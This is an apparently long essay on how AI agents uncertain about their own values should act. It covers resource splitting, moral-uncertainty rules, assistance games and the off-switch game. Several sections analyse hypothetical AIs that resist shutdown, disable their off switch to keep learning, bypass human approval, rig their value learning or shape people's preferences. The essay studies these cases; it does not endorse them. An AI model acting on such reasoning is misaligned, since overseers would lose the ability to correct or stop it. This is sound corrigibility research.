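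A harder question is what it means for U1 to be the agent's true function if U1 doesn't control what the agent does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, decision theorists often define a utility function as whatever function the agent's choices maximise, provided the choices are consistent enough for one to exist. On that definition, the 60/40 agent's function is U3, and the agent has nothing left to be unsure about. Its uncertainty must be about some fact beyond its present choices, such as the contents of a note in its programmer's safe, what Maria wants, or what it would conclude after years of thought. If no such fact exists, then 60 and 40 are weights rather than probabilities.

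### Dividing resources between possible goals

quetzal_rainbow also wanted the agent to save something for the less likely value. Even if it expects no further evidence, it should not turn the whole universe into paperclips. Whether maximising expected utility gives this result depends on how quickly each utility rises with the resources devoted to it.

Let x be the share of resources that goes to paperclips, so that 1 − x goes to flourishing.

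| Utility of a share s | What the agent maximises | Best share for paperclips |
| --- | --- | --- |
| s (linear) | 0.6x + 0.4(1 − x) | 100% |
| √s | 0.6√x + 0.4√(1 − x) | 69% |
| ln s (logarithmic) | 0.6 ln x + 0.4 ln(1 − x) | 60% |

In the linear case, each unit of resources moved from flourishing to paperclips gains 0.6 and loses 0.4, so the agent should put everything into paperclips. With square roots, each extra unit adds less than the one before, so the best division is where the last unit adds equal expected value to each. If x is the share given to paperclips, this happens when 0.6/√x = 0.4/√(1 − x). Squaring gives x/(1 − x) = 2.25, so x is about 0.69. With logarithms, the same step gives x/(1 − x) = 1.5, so x is 0.6 and the division matches the probabilities.

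Diminishing returns alone don't guarantee the less likely goal a share of the resources. If the utility of a share s is ln(1 + s), paperclips get 80% at these probabilities, and everything once their probability passes two thirds. The agent will reserve something for the less likely goal, however lopsided its beliefs are, only if marginal utility grows without limit as the share approaches zero, as it does with the square root or the logarithm.

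The two goals probably wouldn't value resources in the same way. An agent that wants as many paperclips as possible values the billionth as much as the first, so its utility is linear. Human flourishing plausibly has diminishing returns, since the first inhabited planet would matter more than the millionth. If the value of flourishing grows with the square root of the resources devoted to it, while the value of paperclips stays linear, the agent should save one ninth of the universe for people. So an agent unsure which goal is its own would often save some of the universe for people without any special rule.

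If both utilities are linear, the wish conflicts with maximising expected utility. Splitting the resources 60/40 has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52, compared with 0.6 for putting everything into paperclips. Hedging has no value under either of the agent's possible utility functions. The agent would have good reason to hold resources back if it expected to learn more, but quetzal_rainbow's condition rules out learning more.

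Some philosophers would split the resources anyway. Lloyd, in *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, imagines an investment banker who plans to give away her earnings. She is 60% confident in a view that favours global health charities and 40% confident in one that favours future generations. Suppose that, on each view, a dollar does five times as much good when it goes to the cause that view favours. If she gives h% to global health and the rest to future generations, the expected choiceworthiness is 0.6(100 + 4h) + 0.4(500 − 4h) = 260 + 0.8h, which is highest when she gives everything to global health. Lloyd finds a 60/40 split more appropriate, and counts this result against the usual rule of maximising expected choiceworthiness.

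Lloyd considers whether this intuition is just a bias. Investors who can choose from four bond funds and one stock fund often put four fifths of their money into bonds, while similar investors offered four stock funds and one bond fund often put four fifths into stocks. This difference is hard to defend. Lloyd replies that his intuition about the banker survives reflection much better than any he has about investments, and that doubt about values differs from doubt about facts in several ways. The first reply will convince only people who share the intuition.

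Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, argue that dividing resources strictly by probability can also be wasteful. They like the idea, and note that some philanthropists seem to give away billions of dollars on this basis. But suppose Jane thinks creating new people is equally likely to be good or bad. If she gives half her money to a fertility programme and half to a contraception programme, the two cancel out, whereas malaria nets would have done some good on both views. Kaczmarek and colleagues conclude that the agent should imagine representatives of its different views making deals with one another, rather than just give each of them a budget.

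### Comparing the scales

All these calculations assumed that a 10 under U1 and a 10 under U2 mean the same amount, but nothing in the two functions guarantees this. Multiplying a utility function by a positive number changes none of the preferences it describes, including those between gambles. So U2 could just as well give B 100 instead of 10. The agent's expected utility for A would still be 0.6 × 10 = 6, but for B it would be 0.4 × 100 = 40, and the agent should choose B. Multiplying U2 by any factor above 1.5 reverses the choice in the same way.

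The larger scale changes the other results too. Acting now gives 40 and learning first gives 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 100 = 46, so information is worth 6 instead of 4. In the square-root case, the share for paperclips drops from 69% to about 2%. Adding a constant to U2 changes none of these results, because it raises the expected value of every act by the same amount.

Setting the scales of the two functions by a case where they agree can fail, because the exchange rate can depend on which case is used. MacAskill and colleagues show this with two moral views. Utilitarians count every extra year of good life equally, while prioritarians give more weight to benefits for people who are worse off. Both can agree that saving two people of the same age is twice as good as saving one. Suppose saving someone means giving them a drug that adds nine years to their life, and the prioritarian measures a life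 by the square root of its length. If the two people are 16, saving one of them adds 25 − 16 = 9 on the utilitarian scale and √25 − √16 = 1 on the prioritarian scale, so one prioritarian unit equals nine utilitarian ones. If they are 64, the same method makes one prioritarian unit equal to about 17 utilitarian ones.

Sometimes the agent's situation provides a common scale. If a programmer wrote two numerical reward functions and locked one in a safe, the agent can use the numbers as they stand. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a person who is certain that welfare has value but unsure whether beauty does. A unit of welfare is worth the same to her on both views, so she can measure beauty against it. An agent that has to infer its possible goals from patterns of preference may have no common scale. If those goals are paperclips and flourishing, each may have no value under the other hypothesis.

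This is a problem for baturinsky's claim that an agent must deal correctly with uncertainty about values to reach any complex goal. Learning has a clear standard, since an agent that ignores decisive information that is easy to get does worse under every function it might have, but choosing the scale has no similar standard. The 60/40 agent can't work out how many paperclips equal one happy life through better forecasts or more careful planning, and whichever rate it adopts, it will look successful by that rate and wasteful by another.

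A very improbable value can also determine the agent's choice if its scale is large enough compared with the others. If the agent gives a one-in-a-thousand chance to a third function that rates one act at a million, that function adds 1,000 to the act's total, which outweighs both paperclips and people. Philosophers call this the problem of fanaticism, and *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (2023) treats it as a reason not to build artificial agents that maximise expected choiceworthiness.

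### Rules that avoid the comparison

The literature on moral uncertainty offers three main ways to decide without knowing how the scales compare. It is mostly about what people ought to do, but *Value uncertainty* applies its methods to people who doubt that there are moral facts but are unsure what they value.

One response is to put every function on a standard scale. The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed that in each decision, each view's best available option should count equally, and so should each view's worst. Multiplying U2 by 10 then makes no difference, because the rescaling cancels the factor. But rescaling each decision separately can lead an agent to act against all its possible values at once. Suppose the 60/40 agent faces these two decisions in turn. The last column shows the expected score after the agent rescales each function to run from 0 to 1 within the decision.

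| | U1 | U2 | Rescaled score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decision 1: option a | 10 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Decision 1: option b | 0 | 1 | 0.94 |
| Decision 1: option c | −90 | 0 | 0 |
| Decision 2: option d | 1 | 0 | 0.96 |
| Decision 2: option e | 0 | 10 | 0.40 |
| Decision 2: option f | 0 | −90 | 0 |

The agent picks b and then d, for a total of 1 under U1 and 1 under U2. Picking a and e would have given it 10 under each. It chooses the worse pair because of the terrible options c and f, which it never wants, but which each stretch the range of one function and so make that function's other differences look small.

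Lockhart's rule could instead use the best and worst of all possible options, but MacAskill and colleagues find another fault in that version. A view that sorts acts into "forbidden" and "allowed" puts nearly everything at one end or the other of its range. They imagine Sophie, who has 1% credence in such a view and 99% in a form of utilitarianism whose worst possible outcome is ten billion lives of agony. A murderer comes to her door, and a lie would save her family. The shared scale treats the lie as being as bad on the strict view as those ten billion lives are on the utilitarian one, so under the rule she must not lie.

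MacAskill and colleagues prefer to equalise the variance of each view's ratings, a measure of how far they spread around their average. They argue that only this method gives an equal say to views held with equal credence. The agent subtracts the average rating from each option's rating and divides by the standard deviation, the square root of the variance. A view with all its ratings at the two extremes has a large spread for its range, so this method shrinks its ratings, and Sophie can lie. The Stanford Encyclopedia objects that there are infinitely many possible options, so the average depends on how much weight each kind of option gets, and there may be no principled way to set those weights. An agent that counted a million slightly different paperclip factories as separate options would get a different scale from one that counted them as a single option.

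Giving each function an equal say also fits some agents better than others. It makes some sense for an agent that holds both values, like Dana, who cares about welfare and rights, but it is harder to justify if only one of the two functions is the agent's own.

A simpler response is to follow the most probable view and ignore the rest. This needs no scales, and the 60/40 agent would make paperclips. But the advice depends on how finely the agent divides its hypotheses. Suppose it notices that "I want paperclips" could mean wanting steel ones or wanting plastic ones, and gives 30% to each. Human flourishing, at 40%, is now the most probable view, so under the rule the agent should abandon the factories, although it has learned nothing that makes paperclips less likely. MacAskill and colleagues make this objection with two varieties of utilitarianism. Johan Gustafsson, who once defended the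 rule, gave it up for a different reason. In *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, he shows that it can recommend a series of choices that is worse in expectation on every view the person takes seriously. He argues that the same is true of other methods that avoid comparing scales, including the one based on variance.

The remaining response is to let the possible values negotiate. Nick Bostrom and others have suggested a parliament in which competing moral theories are the delegates, an idea that Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2024), in *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, make precise with a formula from the theory of bargaining. For each option, the agent works out how much better it is under each function than the "disagreement point", which is what would happen if the talks failed. It raises each gain to the power of that function's probability and multiplies the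 results. For two functions, it maximises

(U1(a) − d1)^p × (U2(a) − d2)^(1 − p),

where d1 and d2 are the utilities of the disagreement point. If someone multiplies U2 by 10, every option's score rises by the same factor, 10^(1 − p), and the winner stays the same.

quetzal_rainbow suspected that something like this would come close to what the 60/40 agent needs. In the division of the universe, with linear utilities and a disagreement point where neither goal gets anything, the agent maximises x^0.6 × (1 − x)^0.4. The logarithm of that is 0.6 ln x + 0.4 ln(1 − x), the last row of the earlier table, so paperclips get 60%. Bargaining therefore saves something for human flourishing even when both utilities are linear.

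The disagreement point is the weak part, because no real talks take place and so no particular outcome would follow if they failed. In an earlier 2019 draft, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt list several candidates, including the worst available result for each view, doing nothing, and a lottery in which each view's chance of dictating the decision equals its probability. The choice affects the result, so if paperclips would get half the universe without a deal, the formula gives them 80% instead of 60%. They advise picking whichever disagreement point makes the theory give satisfactory answers, but an agent can do that only if it has some independent idea of which answers are satisfactory.

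The result also depends on how many decisions the agent bargains over at once. In the two decisions above, if it takes the worst available result as the disagreement point and bargains over each decision separately, it will choose b and d, as it did under Lockhart's rule. If it bargains over both together, it will choose a and e, because each side can give up what matters little to it. So an agent would ideally settle all its future decisions in one negotiation, which no real agent could carry out.

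Methods that resemble a parliament can still fail to compromise. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) trained artificial agents on versions of the trolley problem, in which someone can prevent deaths by causing another. One moral view counted all harms, and the other counted only harms the agent caused. Under a system called Nash voting, each view voted strategically, with influence in proportion to the agent's credence in it. The agent could push a man in front of the trolley, do nothing, or flip a switch as a compromise. The view with slightly more credence got its way completely, so the agent either pushed the man or did nothing. The agent did learn to compromise when each view was trained without information about which opponent it faced, though the training was somewhat unstable.

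Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's bargaining formula does better in such cases. In their example, one option is worth 1 on the first view and 0 on the second, another is worth the reverse, and a third is worth 0.7 on both. With each view's worst result as the disagreement point, the formula picks the third option whenever each view has a probability of at least 0.3. In the 2019 draft, they tentatively judged bargaining inferior to at least one version of maximising expected choiceworthiness, but in the published paper they leave open which is better.

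An agent could also be unsure which of these rules to follow. It might then need a further rule for choosing among them, and it could be unsure about that rule too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Brian Weatherson thinks this regress defeats the whole project of finding such rules. Philip Trammell has shown that, under moderately strong assumptions, the rules' rankings of the options converge as the agent considers higher levels of rules, so it can eventually be certain what to do without deciding which rule is right.

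## What could teach an agent about its own values, and does the learning end?

The 60/40 agent should give up as much as 4 to find out whether it wants paperclips or human flourishing, but it isn't obvious where it should look. A walker who wonders whether it will rain can check the clouds, because clouds and rain tend to go together. The hypothesis "my final goal is paperclips" predicts nothing about clouds, steel or people, so observations can be evidence for or against it only if something connects the agent's goal to what it observes.

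That connection can be arbitrary. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), by the blogger Scott Alexander, quotes an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Someone tells an AI to make as many staples as possible if snow is purple, and as many paperclips as possible if it isn't. The AI has to look at snow to learn its final goal.

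### Connecting evidence to a goal

Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, leaves the connection to the designer. His agent starts with a set of possible utility functions and a rule that gives each one a probability after any history h of actions and observations. To choose an act a, the agent considers every history that might follow and maximises

Σₕ P(h | a) × [ Σᵤ P(U | h) × U(h) ].

The first probability is an ordinary prediction of what will happen if the agent does a. The second is the probability, under the designer's rule, that U is the right utility function given that history. If the rule is "your utility function is whatever is written on the note in the safe", the agent learns its values by reading the note. It may discover that it misread the note, but it can't discover that the rule is wrong, because the rule determines what its observations mean for its goal.

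In *If We Succeed*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2022) criticises what he calls the standard model of AI, in which people give a machine a fixed objective to optimise. He thinks they will almost never state the objective completely and correctly. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he proposes a machine that aims only to satisfy human preferences, starts out uncertain what they are, and treats human behaviour as the ultimate source of information about them. In this set-up, which researchers call an assistance game, the human and the machine receive the same payoff, but only the human knows what determines it, so the machine has a reason to study her.

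Alexander illustrates the idea with a babysitting robot that takes the children to the park every Saturday. One week the park is on fire, and their mother barricades the door and screams at the robot to stop. A robot with the fixed goal of going to the park would try to get past her, but one whose goal is to do what she wants would take the barricade as evidence that it had misjudged its goal, and stay home.

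Because behaviour is ambiguous, as Maria's was, the robot also needs a theory of how behaviour relates to what people want. A woman who smokes every day and says she wants to stop may value smoking, or she may be addicted to it. The robot can't learn whether to go by her habits or her words by watching her smoke for another year, so the designer has to settle that in the rule.

Alexander doubted in 2022 that anyone knew how to fit assistance games into deep learning, the method behind most modern AI. Researchers have since made some progress on running these games at scale. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes AssistanceZero as the first scalable method for solving them. AssistanceZero learned to help people in Minecraft, a block-building video game, where there were more than 10^400 possible goals.

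In *We Don't Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap* (2024), John Wentworth and David Lorell observe that people often say they were wrong about their own values, for instance when they get something they thought they wanted and find it disappointing. They suggest that the brain treats reward, the signal behind feelings such as enjoyment and disgust, as evidence about what the person values. A person can then revise beliefs about their values as they would any other beliefs.

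Their example is someone who tries escamoles, enjoys them, and concludes that they are good. Then she hears that escamoles are ant larvae, feels disgusted, and thinks less of them. When someone tells her that they are very healthy, her opinion rises again without any new feeling, because she already values health. Later, she realizes that she would feel disgust at any insect in her mouth, so she can learn little about her values from the disgust and partly disregards it.

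Statisticians call that last step "explaining away." Suppose she starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that eating larvae goes against her values. If she has a 90% chance of feeling disgust when it does and a 10% chance when it doesn't, feeling disgust should raise her probability to 90%. But if an inborn aversion to insects gives her a 90% chance of feeling disgust either way, her probability should stay at 50%.

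Wentworth and Lorell describe humans, and it is unclear how much of their account applies to AI. In a follow-up, *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*, they compare reward signals to the only screen on which we can see our values. A machine may have no such screen, because in reinforcement learning, a standard training method, rewards change a program's behaviour but the program need not observe them or have beliefs about them. Wentworth and Lorell distinguish this kind of learning from "learning about" something.

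### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) worked out when uncertainty about what a person wants gives a robot a reason to let her stop it. The robot is considering an act and doesn't know whether she would like the result. It can act at once without consulting her, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or propose the act and let her approve it or press the off switch. This last option is deference, which means letting another party's judgement decide whether or how the agent acts.

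Suppose a robot is considering an act that is worth +10 to a human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If she never makes mistakes, she will approve the act when it is good and stop it when it is bad, so deferring to her is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a robot never does worse by deferring to a rational human, and does strictly better if it thinks the act could turn out either way. The gain is the value of information, because the robot learns from her choice whether the act is good. It would learn nothing about the act from a lightning bolt that might switch it off, so it would have no reason to leave itself exposed to one.

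But people make mistakes. If the human chooses wrongly with probability e, whether the act is good or bad, deferring is worth 0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e. The second row of the table repeats the calculation for a robot that is 99% sure the act is good.

| Probability that the act is good | Act at once | Defer | Deferring is best if |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 | 2 | 6 − 10e | e is below 0.4 |
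| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 − 10e | e is below 0.01 |

In each row, the limit on e equals the probability that the act is bad. So a robot that favours the act will defer only if it thinks it is more likely to be wrong than the human is. This is often sensible. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

A designer could make the robot defer more by making it less sure of what the human wants, but a robot that has no idea what she wants can't tell which act to propose. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this uncertainty reduces the robot's usefulness more when it has more acts to choose from.

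A robot that ignores its uncertainty is even worse. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) models a robot that estimates what a human wants from her past choices. The paper proves that if she is prone to error, the robot will stay under her control only if it represents its own uncertainty. For example, with the numbers above, a robot that rounds 0.6 up to 1 will value acting at 10 and deferring at 10 − 10e, so even a tiny chance of human error makes it act alone.

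The robot may also overestimate how often people make mistakes. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* describes a person who must choose between two options she cannot compare. She may pick one today and the other tomorrow, and the robot will take this for an error. Developers often collect training data for language models this way, by making people choose the better of two answers.

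Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, shows that a small chance of error can be enough to stop a robot from deferring. In one example, a robot called Rob is deciding whether to book a hotel for Alice, and thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking is worth 40 on average, while deferring to Alice is worth 40.5 if she never errs. If Rob thinks her answer has more than about a 1.2% chance of being misleading, it should book without asking.

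Neth also distinguishes deferring from learning. If the chance of a misleading answer is 2%, deferring is worth slightly less than 40. Hearing Alice's answer and then deciding is worth exactly 40, because Rob would book the hotel whatever she said. So Rob has no reason to avoid asking Alice, but it would ignore her if she said no.

### When the agent has learned all it can

The 60% robot could also learn about the human by watching her. Suppose she makes mistakes 5% of the time, so that deferring is worth 5.5. If the robot instead disabled its off switch and studied her for a month, it could then judge the act correctly 99% of the time. This is worth 6 − 10 × 0.01 = 5.9, so the robot should disable the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that the robot in their game learns only from the human's decision about the switch.

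Yudkowsky regards this as a general obstacle. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* sets out his argument using an AI with three possible utility functions. In Alexander's version, these become three theories about what humans want, which are blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. When the AI starts making blue paperclips, its programmer shouts and lunges for the off switch, which seems to rule out blue paperclips.

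Suppose the right product is worth 10 and a wrong one is worth 0. If the AI splits its resources evenly between the two remaining theories, it will get 5. If it lets the programmer switch it off, people will pursue what they want themselves, but less efficiently, for a value of perhaps 7. So the AI should accept shutdown. With a hundred equally likely theories, an even split would be worth only 0.1, and even barely competent people would do better.

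But the AI could also resist shutdown, find out which theory is true, and get the full 10. An AI that can foresee this will resist before it has learned anything. If no evidence could resolve the remaining uncertainty, the AI will act on the average, as the 60/40 agent does when it can't learn more.

It is hard for the designer to prevent this by making the AI believe that it can't learn its goal from people. The AI accepted shutdown only because it believed that people would pursue something close to its true goal, and if they do, it can learn that goal by watching them. Replacing a faulty learning rule is no easier, because the AI will judge the replacement by its current rule and try to keep that rule to preserve its goal.

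This matters because the learning rule might not lead the AI to the right values, and people want an off switch in case it doesn't. Alexander imagines an AI whose final goal is to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour. It is uncertain about human preferences and eager to learn more, so it asks people their favourite colour. They say red, and it kills them all and makes red paperclips.

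### Russell's replies

Alexander's essay also includes an exchange between Russell and Yudkowsky. Russell objects that an AI could become certain of such a terrible goal only if its prior, the probabilities it starts with, ruled out everything but coloured paperclips. Suppose instead that the AI gives a one-in-a-million chance to the hypothesis that humans don't want paperclips at all, and that each human protest is ten times as likely if that hypothesis is true. Seven independent protests would bring the odds to about ten to one in its favour, whereas no number of protests would change a probability that started at zero.

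Russell adds that resisting shutdown in order to keep observing is an act that people might dislike. The AI could be using scarce resources or blocking a railway line while it watches. Unless it is sure that watching is harmless, it has a reason to let people decide whether it should continue. He also doesn't think the AI's final values have to be perfect. If an AI following those values gave people 99.9% of what they could have had, people would probably be far better off than if they had tried to get it themselves.

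Yudkowsky replies that an AI will stop looking for evidence when it expects that more evidence won't be worth gathering, which can happen long before it is certain. He expects that, under any rule people now know how to write, the average of the remaining possibilities would be far from what humans value. He agrees that a rule for learning human values is probably much simpler than a full description of them. But he says that if the rule is wrong, the AI still won't let anyone correct it.

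Alexander concludes that they disagree about whether the AI could end up with a wrong model of human values that nobody can correct. This seems right, and it explains why each can be correct on his own assumptions. If the prior is sound, so is the robot's estimate of its own error rate, and it will overrule people only when that is likely to help them. If the prior is wrong, the robot may estimate that it makes mistakes 1% of the time when it is nearly always wrong. Russell's figure of 99.9% describes a harmless mistake, but a designer could rely on it only if they knew in advance that the rule's mistakes would be harmless.

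*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how an ordinary programming error can cause this problem in an assistance game, originally called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). In its example, a risky act is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50 to the human, and a safe act is worth 1. The robot knows that it is uncertain about her preferences and that her instructions are evidence about them. But in one case in ten, a programmer has written a plus sign instead of a minus, and the robot thinks the risky act is worth either 2 or 54. Both are better than 1, so nothing she says can change its choice, and it carries on even when she orders it to shut down.

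In 5% of cases she loses 50 this way, or 2.5 on average, more than the 2 she could gain if everything went well. Carey suggests adding a small, separate module that obeys shutdown orders without consulting the robot's values. She can then recommend the safe act and order a shutdown if the robot takes the risky path, which gives her an average payoff of 0.9. But a faulty robot that finds a way to avoid receiving the order will still do the damage.

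Even a robot with a perfect prior may have good reason not to defer if it knows things that the human doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) describes an AI that has code for deleting files from a human's computer. Only the human knows which version of the operating system the computer has, and only the AI knows which version the code was written for. The table shows the value of running the code in each of the four equally likely cases.

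| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks first, her best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and approve on version 2.0, which is worth (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. If it runs the older code without asking and asks only about the newer code, the result is (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. So the AI should sometimes bypass her, even though she is perfectly rational and they want the same thing. Garber and colleagues also found cases where the best policy is for the AI to defer less when the human knows more or the AI knows less.

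The human in this game benefits when the AI skips the question. But she may not be able to tell from the outside whether an AI is skipping it for her benefit or because its values are wrong.

### Steering what there is to learn

An agent that learns its values may also try to influence what it learns. Armstrong (2015) points out in *Motivated Value Selection* that an agent already has some values when it starts learning, and these affect how willing it is to learn new ones. Dewey's formula can also create this problem, because it scores each future by the utility functions that would look probable in that future. If the note in the safe determines the agent's goal, and the agent can swap it for a note with an easier goal, swapping may score higher than leaving the original in place.

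*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* gives a version of its banker-or-doctor example in which a child knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father will say "doctor". If banking is easier, the child will ask its mother. It learns nothing from her answer and has, in effect, chosen the easier career.

An unriggable learning process, in which the agent can't shift its expected values in either direction, rules this out. But the paper shows that even an unriggable process can go wrong. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent will play chess as white or black, and gives it the goal of winning with that colour. Before the toss, the agent can choose to swap the two goals while leaving the colours alone. Each goal still has a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable. But after the swap the agent's goal is for its opponent to win, which is much easier to achieve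 than winning itself, so the agent should make the swap.

The paper's stricter condition requires the right utility function to depend only on facts the agent can't change. A note in a sealed safe might meet this condition, but what people want usually doesn't. If Maria's tastes keep changing, her household assistant will never finish learning about them, but it will also have chances to influence how they change. Neth observes that an AI might let Alice switch it off and still have an incentive to make her preferences easier to satisfy. Russell thinks something similar already happens on social media, where algorithms designed to get more clicks learn to make users more predictable.

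### Putting shutdown ahead of other goals

Some recent work doesn't rely on uncertainty to make an agent accept shutdown. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) re-examines a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley about agents that can influence whether someone presses their shutdown button. Under fairly standard assumptions about preferences, an agent that prefers what it expects to happen if nobody presses the button will prevent anyone from pressing it, and an agent with the opposite preference will get someone to press it. An agent that has finished learning about its values will usually have one of these preferences.

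A designer could reward the agent for shutting down, but the reward is hard to set. If obeying an order to shut down is worth 100, a task worth 101 will outweigh it. Carey shows that a large enough reward can also make a robot with the correct values shut itself down and do nothing useful.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* instead gives the shutdown instruction lexical priority. The agent compares its options first by whether they obey the instruction and considers the task only to break ties, so no task can be valuable enough to justify disobeying. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes a similar design for a different reason. It proves that if an agent may be able to tamper with its own rewards, no single reward function can guarantee every standard requirement for an agent that people can correct. The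 paper therefore gives the agent several rewards and ranks those for safety above the one for the task.

### Where the uncertainty comes from

In Dewey's agent and Russell's assistance games, the designer chooses the possible goals, their starting probabilities and what counts as evidence for them. Two robots can be equally good at planning and differ only in these starting probabilities. Suppose both serve a human who makes mistakes 5% of the time. A robot that starts with a 0.6 probability that she wants the act will defer, because deferring has an expected value of 5.5 and going ahead has an expected value of 2. A robot that starts with a probability of 1 will go ahead, because it expects 10 from going ahead and 9.5 from deferring. The second robot is no worse at reaching its goals, and it will never notice that its starting probabilities leave anything out.

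These designs therefore don't support baturinsky's claim that a generally competent AI would naturally become uncertain about its own values. They show how a competent agent would use uncertainty that someone had given it. The uncertainty could even matter for less time in a better learner, because it would run out of useful evidence sooner.

In Wentworth and Lorell's account, by contrast, people feel reward and must infer their values from it, including whether they like ant larvae. If that is right, an agent can be uncertain about its values without anyone having designed it to be. But this uncertainty comes from the way humans get their values, and a much less intelligent creature with similar rewards could be just as uncertain, even if it never thought about the question.

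## Would an agent have to work out what its own goals are?

In Dewey's and Russell's designs, a person builds in the uncertainty. But an agent might also be uncertain because its initial goal is incomplete and nobody could have completed it in advance. In *Superintelligence as superethical*, Petersen (2016) argues that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, would have to work out for itself what any complex goal amounts to, and that this could make it ethical. He argues as devil's advocate against Bostrom's warnings about paperclip maximisers, and takes most of his premises from Bostrom.

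### Does a staple count?

A machine told to maximise paperclips needs a way to decide what counts as a paperclip. Petersen asks whether it should count staples, C-clamps, clips that snap when used, clips in a computer simulation, or clips 20 nanometres long, which are too small to hold ordinary paper. Showing the machine a sample and asking for more like it doesn't help much, because a thing can resemble the sample in its shape, its history or the dust on its surface.

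The answers greatly affect what the machine does. If it shrinks a three-centimetre clip to 20 nanometres and keeps the proportions, the steel in one ordinary clip is enough for more than three billion billion tiny ones. A machine that counts these as paperclips will therefore make almost nothing else. But if a paperclip must have some chance of holding paper, the machine has to leave some paper in the world, and some people to use it. Petersen notes that this machine would be much less threatening.

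No programmer could answer all such questions in advance, so Petersen concludes that the machine must learn its final goal.

### Hume's dilemma

Instrumental goals are fairly easy to learn, because the machine can drop any that stop serving its final goal. It is harder to say what could test the final goal itself. If the machine stops counting tiny clips because they are useless, it must already have been judging clips by their usefulness, which suggests that useful clips were its final goal all along. If it stops counting them for no reason, the change is arbitrary and it hasn't learned anything. Petersen calls this Hume's dilemma, after the philosopher David Hume, who held that beliefs can't change what we want unless we already have some further goal.

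Dewey's agent illustrates the first half of the dilemma, because its fixed learning rule does the work of a final goal.

People do seem to learn new final goals, though. When Scrooge, the miser in Dickens's story, comes to value company and good cheer above money, we think he has changed fundamentally and is better for it. Saying that he always wanted happiness and has just found a better way to get it explains very little, because "happiness" is so vague. Petersen quotes Aristotle's remark that calling happiness the chief good seems a platitude. Petersen prefers specificationism, the view that part of practical reasoning is working out the details of ends that are too abstract to act on. If this is right, there is no sharp line between discovering what you ultimately want and finding a means to something vaguer that you already wanted.

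Some ways of filling in a goal still have to be better than others, and Petersen judges them by their coherence. In coherence reasoning, an agent adjusts its beliefs and goals to fit one another, holding none of them fixed in advance. He thinks this standard has enough content to guide an agent but is too formal to count as a goal. It rules out a goal that both requires and forbids clips under 20 nanometres, as well as making clips from a material the machine believes doesn't exist. The machine's goal can also guide what it learns, since it has a reason to study materials science if it suspects that stronger, lighter clips would serve that goal.

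Petersen thinks a machine trained on several reward signals might reason in a similar way. If its only reward comes from a camera pointed at a pile of paperclips, it may learn to look at photographs of paperclips. Using several signals makes such shortcuts harder, but the machine then has to trade the signals off against one another. Paul Thagard and Karsten Verbeurgt treat this kind of balancing as the model case of coherence. Each link between two thoughts has a weight, and the most coherent set of thoughts is the one that satisfies the links with the greatest total weight.

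The outcome depends on those weights. Suppose the machine can accept either "clips must be able to hold paper" or "tiny clips count", but not both. The first fits what its designers wanted, and this link has a weight of w. The second fits its wish for as many clips as possible, and this link has a weight of 2. The machine will make useful clips if w is more than 2 and tiny ones if w is less. Both results are coherent, so the demand for coherence doesn't determine w, which measures how much the machine cares about what its designers wanted. Hume's dilemma therefore remains, as a question about where the weights come from.

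### From coherence to ethics

Petersen doesn't think coherence alone makes an agent ethical. Some Kantian philosophers, notably Christine Korsgaard, hold that anyone who seeks a consistent policy for acting is thereby committed to morality. Allan Gibbard replied that a thoroughly coherent version of Caligula, the notoriously cruel Roman emperor, could still seek to maximise suffering. Petersen accepts that the Kantian view is highly controversial and relies instead on some unusual beliefs that he expects any superintelligence to have.

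These beliefs concern what makes an agent the same agent over time. The philosopher Sharon Street describes Hortense, who doesn't care about any pain she will feel on a future Tuesday. To save money on anaesthetic, Hortense books painful surgery for a Tuesday. She knows that on the day she will be horrified and try to cancel, so she has to consider hiring thugs to drag her to the hospital. Hortense seems more like two people in conflict than one person with an odd preference. Petersen concludes that a coherent agent must be able to count on its future selves to cooperate.

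It is hard to say who those future selves are for software, because a program can be copied, merged with another or rewritten overnight. Bostrom suggests that we might sort such agents by their purposes rather than their bodies or memories, and calls a line of agents with a shared purpose a "teleological thread". The paperclip machine would then have no reason to distinguish a later version of itself from a separate machine that carries on its work.

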